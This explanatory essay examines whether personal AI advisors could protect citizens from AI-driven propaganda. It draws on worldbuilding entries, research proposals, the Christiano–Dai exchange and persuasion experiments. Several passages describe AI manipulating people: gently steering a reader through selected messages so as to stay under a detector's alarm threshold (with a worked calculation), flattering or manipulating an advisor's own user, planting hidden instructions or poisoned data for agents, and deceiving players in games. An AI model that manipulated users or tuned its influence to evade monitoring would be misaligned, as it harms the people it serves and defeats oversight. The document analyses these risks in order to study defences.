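# Personal AI Advisors as a Defense Against Manipulation in Visions of AI-Assisted Democracy

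## What personal AI advisors are expected to do for citizens

A personal AI advisor is an AI system that one person relies on over time for information, advice and the screening of messages. A chatbot that someone consults every day about the news already comes close. More ambitious designs would read a person's mail and social media feed alongside them, check claims as they arrive and learn from years of earlier conversations. Some writers on AI and democracy see a civic use for such systems as well as a private one. If AI makes propaganda cheap to produce, plentiful and tailored to each reader, perhaps AI can also help protect readers from it.

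The shield assumption is the premise that personal AI advisors will protect citizens from propaganda and manipulation. People who rely on it seldom argue for it. They include it as a detail in stories about the 2040s, an item in a list of products somebody ought to build, or a conditional statement in a research paper. They also mean different things by it, because the AI systems they describe screen different things.

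### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication. A doctor who urges a patient to stop smoking is persuading, and so is a candidate who asks for votes on a doorstep. Manipulation is persuasion that works by misrepresenting facts or exploiting biases rather than by giving sound reasons. A personal AI advisor has to stop manipulation and let other persuasion through. Democracy depends on persuasion, so an advisor that blocked all of it would be worse than having no advisor.

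Sometimes that is easy. Suppose a text message falsely tells voters in one district that their polling station has closed and that they may vote a day late. The message works only by deceiving people, and nobody would defend it as fair campaigning. An advisor with access to the election office's website could refute it in seconds.

Now suppose a campaign for longer prison sentences releases a short film about a woman attacked by a man a week after his early release. Every detail is accurate. Critics say the film exploits the bias of judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, and so leaves viewers with an exaggerated sense of the danger. Defenders answer that the harm was real, that statistics don't convey what such harm is like, and that anger is a reasonable response to it. A fact-check can't settle this, because the two sides agree on the facts and disagree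 about whether the viewer's anger counts as a reason. An advisor that flags the film comes close to taking a side on sentencing, and much political speech is more like the film than like the text message.

### Filters for advertising and feeds

In 2022, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, ran a *Worldbuilding competition* to counter media depictions that it found overwhelmingly dystopian. It offered up to $100,000 in prizes for detailed fictional worlds that showed a plausible and hopeful future with advanced AI. The contest drew 144 teams from 44 countries, and 20 entries reached the final. Each team had to submit a timeline from 2022 to 2045, two short stories about a day in somebody's life, answers to a set of questions, and a piece of art, video or music.

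The rules required a world in 2045 that was "not dystopian", where artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that is capable across a broad range of domains) had existed for at least five years without major wars or other global catastrophes. The organizers asked for believable worlds and said that worldbuilding is not prediction. An entry in which AI protects people from manipulation is weak evidence that it would, because a world where the protection failed badly might have broken the rules. The entries are better evidence of which protections people think of when they must imagine such a future turning out well.

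"Computing Counsel", one of the third-place winners, has the most explicit contest between protector and persuader. *Imagine A World* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's podcast series about the entries, summarizes it as a world where advertisers compete with ad-filtering technologies. Their arms race ends the internet in its present form. Some consumers become addicted to AI-generated art that suits their tastes too well, while others boycott media technologies. Yet these conflicts mostly leave people better off, with better data and advice from new AI systems and smaller, closer social networks.

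The AI in this story screens advertising, which is easier and less risky than screening political messages. An advertisement can often be recognized by who paid for it, and a reader who never sees it usually loses little, whereas a campaign message may be the only notice a voter gets of what a candidate intends. The filters do not win in the Institute's account. The fight ruins the medium in which it takes place, and people's lives improve because of good advice, though the summary only asserts that the advice is good. The Institute adds that it does not endorse the worlds it presents. Not every winner imagined AI bringing people closer to a common view. In "Hall of Mirrors", the subject of another episode of *Imagine A World* (2023), AI splits society into separate media bubbles.

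The HARMONIC AGI Team, another entrant, gave citizens something closer to a personal filter. On Synergy Engine, the team's imagined social network, bots belonging to users and to organizations "moderate and interconnect flows" in people's information feeds. The team gives this idea only one sentence and does not say how a bot would decide what to hold back, or whose bot would prevail when an organization wanted a user's attention and the user did not want to give it.

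*Design Sketches* (2026), a January 29 research note from the research organization Forethought, proposes a less fanciful version of the same idea. It describes five tools that could help people make decisions they would later endorse. One of them, "aligned recommender systems", would fill a person's feed with material that the person is still glad to have seen weeks later, whereas present systems mostly select for whatever holds attention now. The new recommender could be its own platform or an add-on that filters what existing platforms serve. Forethought expects those platforms to resist the add-on because it would draw attention away from the content that earns them advertising money, which suggests a plausible commercial motive for the struggle in "Computing Counsel". Forethought also admits that people may be poor judges of which content did them good, even in retrospect.

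### Checks on false and misleading claims

Screening what people say about public affairs is harder, and the fiction covers it only briefly. In *Timeline to 2045* (2022), a contest entry that the futurist David Wood published on the blog dw2, AI-driven fake news provokes riots in 2023 that kill more than 10,000 people. By the mid-2030s, AI has improved online discussion so visibly through "real-time fact-checking" that China embraces fuller democratic reforms. Wood does not explain how the fact-checking became accurate or why people with opposed loyalties came to believe it, though the contest's limit of 250 words per answer partly excuses the omission.

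Wood's fact-checker is part of public life, whereas a personal advisor answers to one person. This difference matters because, in the same entry, the use of the AGI varies across the world with the policies of political leaders. A fact-checker under their direction could protect citizens from other falsehoods but not from official ones.

*Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), an overview by Forethought, comes closer to the definition of manipulation given above. One tool it proposes, "rhetoric highlighting", would automatically flag sentences that are persuasive but misleading, or that misrepresent the work they cite. Another would show how reliable a speaker's past statements on a topic have been and attach a warning to speakers with bad records. The overview also proposes tests that would let people compare AI systems and pick the ones that most reliably avoid bias, manipulation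 and sycophancy, which is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Proposing such tests implies that Forethought does not take an honest assistant for granted. It offers all of these ideas as early sketches to encourage builders.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, give the most careful statement of the shield assumption in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They discuss epistemic agents, which are AI systems that pursue knowledge-related goals without continuous human input and shape what people come to know. They suggest that such an agent might serve as an "epistemic backstop" against some forms of manipulation and deception. It would flag rhetorical fallacies and factual errors in political discourse in real time. It could also sit in on a meeting with a lawyer, doctor or financial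 broker, where it would translate the jargon, check the advice for conflicts of interest and suggest questions to ask. As an "attention guardian", it could filter out irrelevant advertisements and clickbait.

The backstop flags errors and leaves the judgment to the user, so it is more modest than the AI screen that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has described, which people's messages would pass through. Even so, Marchal and colleagues say only that an agent could play this part "if robustly grounded" in factual accuracy and critical reasoning, and much of their paper concerns what such grounding would take. The agent would need to have proven competence in the subject, lay out its evidence so that others could prove it wrong, and be honest about the limits of what it knows. They observe that current models frequently confuse established fact, inference, opinion and speculation,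 which a backstop for political debate would constantly have to tell apart.

Marchal and colleagues list risks that could make the backstop fail. Attackers can plant misleading data in the sources an agent consults, or hide instructions for it in a web page. An agent that tailors information may filter out material classed as too complex or distressing for its user, and so confine the user to an "epistemic silo". It may also flatter the user. People who rely on a machine to judge for them may get worse at judging. Marchal and colleagues thus argue that protection is possible under demanding conditions, but their paper is conceptual, and experiments are needed to test whether an agent that met those conditions would protect anyone.

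### Stand-ins for a citizen's attention

César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, argues that people have too little time for direct democracy in *Augmented Democracy*, a set of questions and answers that accompanies a 2018 TED talk. When the city of Madrid let residents decide on about €30 million of public investment in one round, only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean website that asks citizens about bills in the senate gets a few thousand votes per bill. Hidalgo doesn't think another voting website would help, and instead proposes a "digital twin", a software agent that learns one citizen's views and extends that citizen's attention to hundreds of decisions.

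A citizen would train the twin by answering questionnaires and correcting its wrong guesses, and could also volunteer reading habits, purchases and social media behavior. An algorithm would combine this information with the text of a bill to predict how the citizen would vote. Citizens would choose the algorithm from an open marketplace and could replace it at any time. They would keep their data in a store of their own, chosen much as people choose an email provider. In the experiments Hidalgo has in mind, the votes would not be binding. Each prediction would stay private, and the system would publish only totals.

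This AI sifts legislation, and Hidalgo does not present it as a defense against propaganda. It might look like one because a twin that votes on settled preferences would not react to a rumor on the eve of a vote. But the twin learns from what its owner reads and posts, so if a long propaganda campaign has already changed those habits, it will reproduce the change across hundreds of bills.

Around 2019, Hidalgo was asked whether people were prepared to make complex political decisions and answered "For the most part, no". Hidalgo said much the same of the technology, citing a voice assistant that could not understand song requests in Spanish. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo later tried the idea with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024). They used data from 267 volunteers who, during Brazil's 2022 presidential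 election, had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policy proposals. The researchers trained four models on the choices of half the volunteers, together with details such as age, sex, education and political leaning. The models then predicted the other half's choices from the same kind of details.

The predictions were right 69 to 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. All four models did better for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and better for people with a college education than for people without. The models, among them GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are now several generations old, so their overall accuracy is weak evidence of what a twin could do today. The differences between groups are a more lasting worry, because an advisor that understands some groups better than others would presumably protect them better too. The experiment also tested a more limited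 version of Hidalgo's proposal, in which the models predicted people's choices from their demographic profiles without having learned from any of them individually.

That gap is relevant to a criticism in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, which faults every version of the digital twin since augmented democracy for giving citizens no further say over how the twin represents them. The criticism fits the Brazilian experiment but seems too strong for Hidalgo's original design, in which people correct their twins and can dismiss the algorithm. Gudiño and colleagues also want agents that are easy to switch. It is unclear whether busy people would use those rights, since the scheme starts from the observation that they do not have the time.

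Related proposals vary in how much they delegate to AI. Swissinfo reports on a plan by the economists Hans Gersbach and César Martinelli for referendums in two rounds. Digital twins would vote in the first, and the public would discuss the nonbinding result. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes an assistant that continuously learns a person's political preferences and could advise on donations and candidates. Such an assistant would do more than screen persuasion. It would itself persuade when it recommended a candidate, and the user's trust would make it very well placed to do so.

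### Warnings about the user's own choices

Forethought's "guardian angel", another tool in the January note, would monitor the user instead of the messages. It would run continuously across a person's mail, chat, documents and phone, and step in when the person was about to do something risky, wasteful, unkind or at odds with their stated values. One set of detectors would look for common pitfalls, such as legal, financial or privacy mistakes, and another for signs that the person was too tired, hurried or upset to decide well. Depending on the severity, the system might do nothing, show a faint visual cue, ask a question or give an explicit warning with its reasons. If the user had opted in, it could also alert a trusted outsider. Forethought suggests starting small, for example with a plug-in that catches angry emails before they are sent.

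This design could help against propaganda in a way that a message filter cannot, although it does not address propaganda directly. Manipulators often depend on haste and anger. If a guardian angel notices that someone is angry and about to give $500 to a campaign at midnight, it can suggest waiting until morning without judging whether the fundraising email was manipulative. It would therefore avoid the dispute over the prison film. However, it would also dampen people's response to honest appeals, including those for causes that deserve anger.

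Forethought argues that the tool is feasible because no component is "obviously out of reach today", and it expects the remaining difficulties to ease over the next few years. It is much less sure that people would adopt the tool. Many will not care enough to look for such products, and those who do will need to trust them highly. A guardian angel that gave too many unnecessary warnings would annoy people, and even a reliable one might seem paternalistic. Forethought uses the term "fallen angels" for closely related tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices.

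### Four claims inside one assumption

For a personal AI advisor to protect a citizen, four separate things have to be true.

The recognition claim is that the advisor can tell manipulation from honest persuasion, even when the manipulator has equally good AI. Wood and the HARMONIC AGI Team assume this, while Marchal and colleagues make it a condition. The false message about the polling station is fairly easy to classify, but the film about the released prisoner might be impossible for any advisor to classify, however capable, because reasonable people disagree about whether it is manipulative.

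The claim of response is that people act on what their advisors tell them. A correct warning doesn't help someone who ignores it or never installed the software. The share of manipulative messages stopped is the share the advisor recognizes multiplied by the share of its warnings the user heeds. If the advisor catches nine in ten manipulative messages and the user heeds nine in ten warnings, together they stop about 81 percent of the messages. If the user heeds only three in ten warnings, the figure drops to 27 percent, and even perfect detection would raise it only to 30 percent.

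Openness is the claim that screening does not cut people off from what they need to hear. An advisor raises a false alarm when it warns about or blocks a message that was honest and useful. Any advisor can miss less manipulation by screening more strictly, but it will then raise more false alarms. These hardly matter in an ad filter, but they are more serious in politics because the blocked message may be the one that would have shown the citizen they were mistaken.

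The last claim is loyalty, meaning that the advisor does not manipulate its own user. An advisor might manipulate its user on instructions from the company that runs it, an advertiser or a government, or without instructions, through flattery it picked up in training. Without loyalty, the abilities described in the other claims could be used against the user. An advisor that can spot every weak argument can also build a convincing one, and a user who heeds nine warnings in ten will also heed most of the false ones. The guardian angel's record of when its owner is tired, rushed or upset would be as useful for exploiting the owner at those moments as for protecting them.

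## Whether a defender can recognize whatever an attacker can devise

A 2021 exchange between Paul Christiano and Wei Dai contains a better argument for the claim that a defender can recognize whatever an attacker devises than usually appears in the visions that rely on it. Christiano is the researcher who described an AI screen for people's messages, and Dai is a cryptographer who has long written about how AI might distort human reasoning about values. Christiano had written a story in which AI systems run factories, investments and armies that people no longer understand. Dai asked what kept the people in that world from going collectively insane while nations, parties and individuals aimed AI-written propaganda at one another. Christiano replied that the AI in the story, though it fails its users in other ways, is still reliable enough to defend them against propaganda, so most people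 never encounter hostile content.

### The parity argument

Dai suspected that people could protect themselves from manipulation only by retreating into a bubble of trusted humans and machines. Christiano pictured a less drastic response. In the future he describes, people receive so many messages that they ignore those from strangers, and a sender usually can't force anyone to look at one. Automated systems first examine most messages and tell the reader what effect the sender intends. The reader then decides whether to open the message and how to respond.

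Personal AI advisors can protect their users only if they can spot a manipulative message written by an excellent AI. The parity argument is that they can, because recognizing such a message takes about as much skill as devising it. Suppose a campaign against a new bus lane has an AI write a thousand versions of a letter to one shopkeeper. The AI predicts that the version hinting that ambulances will get stuck will move the shopkeeper most, even though the shopkeeper would dismiss the hint after looking at the plans, so the campaign sends that one. An equally capable advisor that reads the letter can make the same prediction and warn the shopkeeper. The advisor has to recognize that the letter would move the shopkeeper for reasons the shopkeeper would not endorse, but it doesn't need to know who wrote the letter or whether the writer was sincere.

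The advisor's next step should depend on the attack. Christiano suggested that if a message invites a false inference, the advisor should explain the likely mistake, and if a message contains a threat, it should help the reader stick to a chosen policy on threats.

The defender starts from a difficult position but has some structural advantages, such as control over what to read and the option of demanding deposits or legal liability from senders. Christiano compared the problem to computer security, and thought it not especially hard in principle but possibly too hard for civilization to cope with. Some people would protect themselves better than others, and the most easily manipulated would lose their influence over the future for a time. Christiano expected many of them to regain it later, for example through states that still cared about their welfare. A temporary loss of influence may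 be tolerable when the concern is humanity's long-run prospects, but in an election the most easily manipulated citizens still vote, and whoever manipulates them gains their votes.

### What the formal version proves

Christiano also stated the argument more exactly, using three quantities. X is the judgment a person would reach after an ideal process of deliberation. Nobody can run that process, so the advisor observes X', the judgment the person actually reaches. From X' and everything else it knows, the advisor forms X'', its best guess about X, and acts on that. An attacker sends a message M to distort X', hoping that this will also distort X''.

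It will not carry through in any direction the attacker can predict, provided the advisor knows everything the attacker knows. Christiano called this easy to derive and left out the steps, which are short. Let I stand for the attacker's information, and E[X | I] for the best estimate of X given I. Sending M doesn't alter X, because X is what the person would conclude under ideal conditions, whatever they happen to say after reading their mail. The advisor's estimate is X'' = E[X | I, M, X']. Before the person has reacted, the attacker can ask what that estimate will be on average:

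E[X'' | I, M] = E[X | I, M] = E[X | I]

The first equality is the law of iterated expectations, which says that the best forecast of a later, better-informed estimate is today's estimate. The second equality holds because the attacker chose M using only I, so M adds no information about X. The last expression does not contain M, so every message the attacker could send leads to the same X'' on average.

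In a hypothetical example, an advisor rates its user's support for a ballot measure from 0 to 100. Before hearing from the user, it expects X to be about 50, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 10. The user's stated opinions normally track X with an error of about 5 points. If the user says 60, the standard formula for combining two uncertain sources gives that statement a weight of 0.8, and the advisor estimates X at 58. Then a propagandist sends the user a film that raises viewers' support by 10 points on average, but by much more in some viewers than in others, so the typical error grows to 10. The user says 70. The advisor subtracts the 10 points, gives the noisier statement a weight of only 0.5, and estimates X at 55.

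The propagandist gains nothing on average, but the user is still worse off because the advisor now gives the user's own opinion less weight. Christiano noted that a message that predictably shifts X' makes X' less informative about X. An attacker who wants confusion more than any particular result can therefore succeed even against an ideal advisor.

Another limitation is that the proof protects X'', while a ballot records X'. Christiano had in mind AI systems that act on people's behalf, where X'' decides what happens. In the example, the user still supports the measure at 70 and will vote that way unless the advisor's correction changes their mind. The alternative is to let the advisor cast the vote, as a binding version of Hidalgo's digital twin would.

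Christiano listed several ways reality differs from the simple case. Nobody has a definition of the ideal process, and Christiano thought it was probably something people do together. A neighbor's letter about the bus lane is therefore hard to classify, since it might contaminate X' but might equally belong in ideal deliberation. Deferring to a person is also different from treating that person's judgment as evidence. Many citizens would resent an AI advisor that heard 70 and acted on 55, however good its statistics. Other people's behavior is also evidence about X, and attackers may know things about those people that the defender doesn't.

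### An attack that looks like conversation

Dai's main objection was based on a scenario in which Dai tells an AI assistant to talk with Christiano in Dai's name, possibly over a very long time. The assistant would try to maximize the chance that Christiano would adopt some religion, ideology or moral theory and spread it to friends, while minimizing the risk of a warning from Christiano's systems. To an observer, this would look like two people who enjoy arguing about ethics. Dai asked for one sentence that the defending AI might say to Christiano during such a conversation. Christiano asked in return for a more concrete attack, because the right defense depends on the attack.

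Dai guessed that the defender might model what an uncompromised Dai would naturally say and flag anything unusual, but worried that such filters would enforce conformity. Christiano preferred to judge a message by its effects, but that requires a standard for telling good effects from bad. The advisor can check the ambulance hint against the plans for the bus lane, but it has nothing similar to consult about a subtle mistake in moral philosophy. Dai argued that neither Christiano nor his AI could detect such a mistake unless someone had first worked out which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true conclusions in philosophy, a problem known as metaphilosophy.

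This objection applies even if attacker and defender have equally capable AI. The parity argument shows that both can make the same prediction about what a reader will come to believe, and the attacker needs only that prediction to choose words that work. The defender must also judge whether the reader would endorse being moved by those words, which two equally capable systems could both be unable to do. Political disputes usually include some questions on which research can make progress, such as whether longer prison sentences reduce crime, and an advisor can check claims about these. They also include questions closer to Dai's case, such as how much weight retribution deserves.

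Christiano answered by distinguishing two situations. In the first, which Christiano had been thinking of, people go about their ordinary business while attackers try to trick or threaten them. In the second, people try to work out together what is right, but some participants are saboteurs and nobody can find the answer alone. Christiano suggested that in the second situation people could tell their AI not to treat untrusted material as evidence about what is good, and could put off moral deliberation until rapid technological change was over. Christiano was unsure they would wait, since they might keep arguing online and tell their AI not to protect them. Christiano was also unsure whether communities could recover mutual trust afterward, but worried less about this.

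A democracy can't wait in this way, because elections are held on schedule and many of them depend on questions about what is right. Citizens who stopped treating strangers' arguments as evidence about justice would be safe from Dai's attack, but they would also lose much of what makes an election more than a count of existing opinions. Christiano's reply is persuasive for scams, threats and false rumors, but much less so for political argument.

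### Selecting among honest messages

Christiano then restated Dai's attack in a form easier to analyze. The attacker drafts a few things a person might plausibly say and sends whichever one moves the target furthest toward a chosen conclusion. Each draft is natural, and a conversation made of randomly chosen drafts would end at a conclusion the target endorses. The harm comes from always choosing the draft that pushes one way. Campaigners do something similar when they pick true but one-sided facts for a leaflet. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion by language models, gives the selective use of facts as its example of a case where there may be "no bright line" between rational and manipulative persuasion.

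Christiano argued that the defender can still catch this attacker eventually. The advisor can detect that a message pushes toward the conclusion, but at first it can't determine whether that happened by chance. After several such messages, it can detect that the errors consistently favor the same conclusion and treat the next push toward it as especially harmful.

A simple calculation illustrates how far an attacker might shift a reader's belief before the advisor raises an alarm. The calculation is not part of the exchange, and its assumptions are invented. Suppose each natural message shifts the reader's belief by a random amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Honest shifts then tend to cancel out, and their total after k messages has a standard deviation of √k. The advisor raises an alarm when the total shift reaches three standard deviations, or 3√k. The attacker writes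 n drafts of each message and sends the one with the strongest shift. If the average shift from these selected messages is m, the total after k messages is about mk. It reaches the alarm level when k = 9/m², at which point the total shift is 9/m.

| Attacker sends | Average push per message | Messages before the alarm | Total push by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of 2 drafts | 0.56 | about 28 | about 16 |
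| The best of 5 drafts | 1.16 | about 7 | about 8 |
| The best of 10 drafts | 1.54 | about 4 | about 6 |

The gentle attacker, who picks from only two drafts, moves the reader almost three times as far as the forceful one before the alarm sounds. Halving the push per message quadruples the number of messages the attacker can send before the alarm, which doubles the total push. An attacker with years to work therefore does best by pushing gently. A deadline helps the defender. If only ten messages can reach the reader before election day, no attacker can move the reader more than about 9.5 units without setting off the alarm.

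The advisor could also lower the alarm threshold to 2√k, which would limit the gentle attacker to about 13 messages and 7 units. But a single check at that level flags about one honest correspondent in 44, compared with one in 740 at the higher level. Checking after every message would raise even more false alarms. Attackers can also respond by spreading their messages over many accounts. The advisor would then have to add up pushes by topic instead of by sender, and a sincere change of opinion among the reader's friends would start to look like an attack.

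The calculation favors the advisor by assuming it knows that honest messages average zero. If the facts favor the bus lane, well-informed friends will push that way in message after message, perhaps by 0.56 each time, and the alarm will sound at about the 28th message even though nobody has manipulated anyone. Christiano recognized this difficulty. A capable defender can tell which of two messages pushes harder, but it never sees the drafts the attacker discarded, so it may be unable to distinguish a steered conversation from one that heads the same way for good reasons.

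Christiano thought this could happen only when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and the reader and advisor don't, or when the advisor has to defer to a process that involves other people. Such cases are common in politics. A town's residents know best what happened to them when its factory closed, and the people the police stop know best how the police behave. Most voters learn of such things only from messages, which somebody has usually selected.

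### Why equal skill is not the default

Even where the parity argument works, the advisor must be as capable as the attacker. A citizen with a free advisor might face a campaign using the best commercial model. Researchers have begun to study this mismatch by testing weaker monitors against stronger persuaders.

Christiano had an older and broader idea that also depends on good AI keeping up with bad. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) considers the premise that, whatever strategy an AI with harmful goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could gain about as much with an analogous strategy. Dai objected that people cannot copy a strategy they don't understand, and that an AI which respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that simply pursues its goals well. Christiano answered that the user need not supply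 the strategy. On his account, the user could simply tell the AI to acquire influence that the user can direct later, and the AI could identify the resources worth having as well as its rivals could.

That answer works better for money than for opinions, because an AI can invest for someone who doesn't understand the investments, but it can't reach a political conclusion for someone without replacing that person's judgment. In the same discussion, Dai distinguished actions whose rationale a person can understand, with AI help if necessary, from actions a person can evaluate only by running a procedure that returns a score. A warning about very subtle manipulation might be little more than a score. The strategy-stealing assumption could also hold while the shield assumption failed. If two parties manipulate voters equally well, each may keep its share of influence, but the voters are no better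 protected.

Defenders may also lag because it is easier to train a model to persuade than to explain things correctly, as Beth Barnes argued in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). To train a persuasive model, a developer can pay people to chat with it and then ask what they believe. At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations. Training a model to give correct explanations requires experts to check them, which is much harder to do on that scale. Companies that don't want to manipulate anyone may still produce persuasive models if they train on customer feedback, since customers tend to reward answers that confirm what they already believe. A reader commented under the essay that the gap is probably widest in philosophy, where it is as easy as anywhere to ask people whether an argument persuaded them, but hardly anyone knows what would make it correct. Dai's attacker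 would therefore have plenty of training data for philosophical arguments, while the defender would have almost none.

Barnes also gave reasons to doubt that persuasion would become very powerful soon. Evolution has presumably made people hard to manipulate in short encounters with those they have no reason to trust. And what people say just after a conversation poorly predicts what they will believe or do months later, so training on this easily collected data may produce only persuaders whose effects don't last.

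Experiments with games offer some direct evidence on whether skill at deceiving comes with skill at detecting deception. *WOLF* (2025), a paper on AI deception in the party game Werewolf, reviews several earlier studies in which it did not. In *Hoodwinked*, GPT-4 lied convincingly as an impostor, but detection was weak. Models in *The Traitors* told lies and easily fell for them, and in *OpenDeception* they often planned to deceive but rarely detected the intentions of others. These results are weaker evidence against parity between attacker and defender than they seem, because an impostor knows who the impostor is and the other players don't. Poor detection may therefore reflect missing knowledge as much as missing skill. The models are also old, and *WOLF* notes that earlier work did not systematically measure which individual statements players recognized as lies. Still, a citizen's advisor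 will often lack knowledge in the same way, because a campaign knows what it has left out of its leaflet and the advisor may not.

Timing could matter as much as skill. Barnes suggested that there is probably a "point of no return" once very persuasive systems are common, because the people who control them could then co-opt any effort to make AI truthful. Filters that people had adopted earlier and had good reason to trust could protect them from those systems. On this view, if an advisor takes two years to catch up with the persuasive systems, its intended users may already trust something else.

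One of the tools that Barnes proposed would not need to recognize manipulation, because it could treat every message alike. This browser extension would edit text and video to deliver the same ideas without powerful rhetoric or charisma, or with less attractive actors. However, it would tone down the film about the released prisoner whether or not viewers' anger was a sound response.

Barnes also described how a defense might turn into persuasion. In a pessimistic scenario, technology companies under pressure over fake news attach automatic replies to disputed posts and tune the replies to combat disinformation more successfully. This comes close to training a system to persuade people to accept the positions of experts and authorities. A company that judged its personal advisor by how many users believed its warnings would create a similar incentive.

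### Training detectors against persuaders

If detectors lag because they lack training data, developers could use AI persuaders to generate it. Tom Davidson proposed in 2023 that AI could strengthen human defenses against manipulation in this way. Lukas Finnveden (2024), in *Project ideas*, describes the goal as AI that recognizes and points out arguments that are persuasive whether their conclusions are true or false.

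This criterion avoids much of the difficulty of defining ideal deliberation. Persuaders could argue for the correct answer to half of a set of questions and for a wrong answer to the other half, before human judges who don't know which is which. If one technique convinces 60 percent of judges whether the conclusion is true or false, a judge who is convinced by it learns nothing about which it is. If another convinces 80 percent when the conclusion is true and 20 percent when it is false, being convinced multiplies the odds that the conclusion is true by four. A detector could learn to flag the first technique and not the second without a theory of manipulation. It would probably flag the moving story of a single victim, because a film about a wrongly convicted prisoner could use the same technique to argue for shorter sentences, but it would at least treat both campaigns alike.

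The method depends on questions with known answers. Finnveden acknowledges that areas without them, including many parts of philosophy, are more difficult, and hopes that what works on checkable questions will also help there. A detector that had learned to spot misleading analogies in history and medicine could plausibly spot some in ethics. But nobody could confirm this by the same test, and Dai's attacker can choose topics without known answers.

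Davidson's proposal also creates a risk of manipulation, because a laboratory must build strong persuaders to train a good detector, then keep them from leaking or being used for other purposes. The detector has other uses too. University of Groningen's *Researcher*, a fictional case, describes a developer whose speech system detects manipulation in real time to protect people from scams and high-pressure sales. A political consulting firm offers a lucrative license to use the system to make campaign speeches more persuasive. The developer can refuse, or accept on the ground that the technology is neutral.

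If recognizing manipulation takes about as much skill as devising it, as the parity argument holds, then anyone with a good detector has most of what an attacker needs. A personal advisor that millions of people use can't stay secret, so attackers could test thousands of drafts on their own copies, discard those it flags and send the most effective of the rest. The best protection may be for each advisor to evaluate messages partly on the basis of years of private conversations with its user. Attackers wouldn't have seen those conversations, so a draft that gets past a new copy may still fail against the user's own advisor.

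## How persuasive AI systems have become

An advisor that defends a citizen in writing now has to withstand AI systems that are more persuasive than champion debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of skilled human persuader in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI was more persuasive in every comparison except one, in which the researchers slowed it down.

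### Contests with expert persuaders

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about UK policy, discussed the statement by text with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. They did not know whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders, which included models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok families, had instructions to argue with facts and evidence. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people toward its side, compared with the control group.

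| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI faced strong human competition. In the tournament, 1,154 online workers competed over four rounds, and roughly the top tenth went on to face the AI. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Even so, the highest estimated effect for any one human was 9.9 points. Among participants who opposed the statement at the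 start, 48 percent of those who talked with an AI came to support it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of humans.

The coaching tested whether people could learn from the AI that had beaten them. In two four-hour sessions, 43 of the debaters used a tool that let them talk with the AI, read its instructions, and see how much each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterward they made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could have been chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

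The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

The experiment's rules may have exaggerated the humans' disadvantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the humans' messages, and the humans could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaign volunteer can paste in prepared paragraphs, so the gap in persuasiveness between a volunteer and an AI might be smaller.

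The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. People may readily give away a pound they have just received, so this is weak evidence about large donations or votes.

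### Many claims, delivered quickly

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's advantage to the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of humans and AIs, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no detectable difference in persuasiveness between humans and AIs.

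Some of this evidence is only correlational. Slowing the AI also shortened its messages, and long, fast messages may give people less opportunity to think of objections. It is also unclear why more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. If so, making many claims would exploit a bias, and would count as manipulation even if every claim were true.

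An earlier and larger set of experiments supports the same explanation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. Reading a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by about 9. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 points on average, and telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Two other strategies were less persuasive than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience.

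### Training for persuasion and its cost in accuracy

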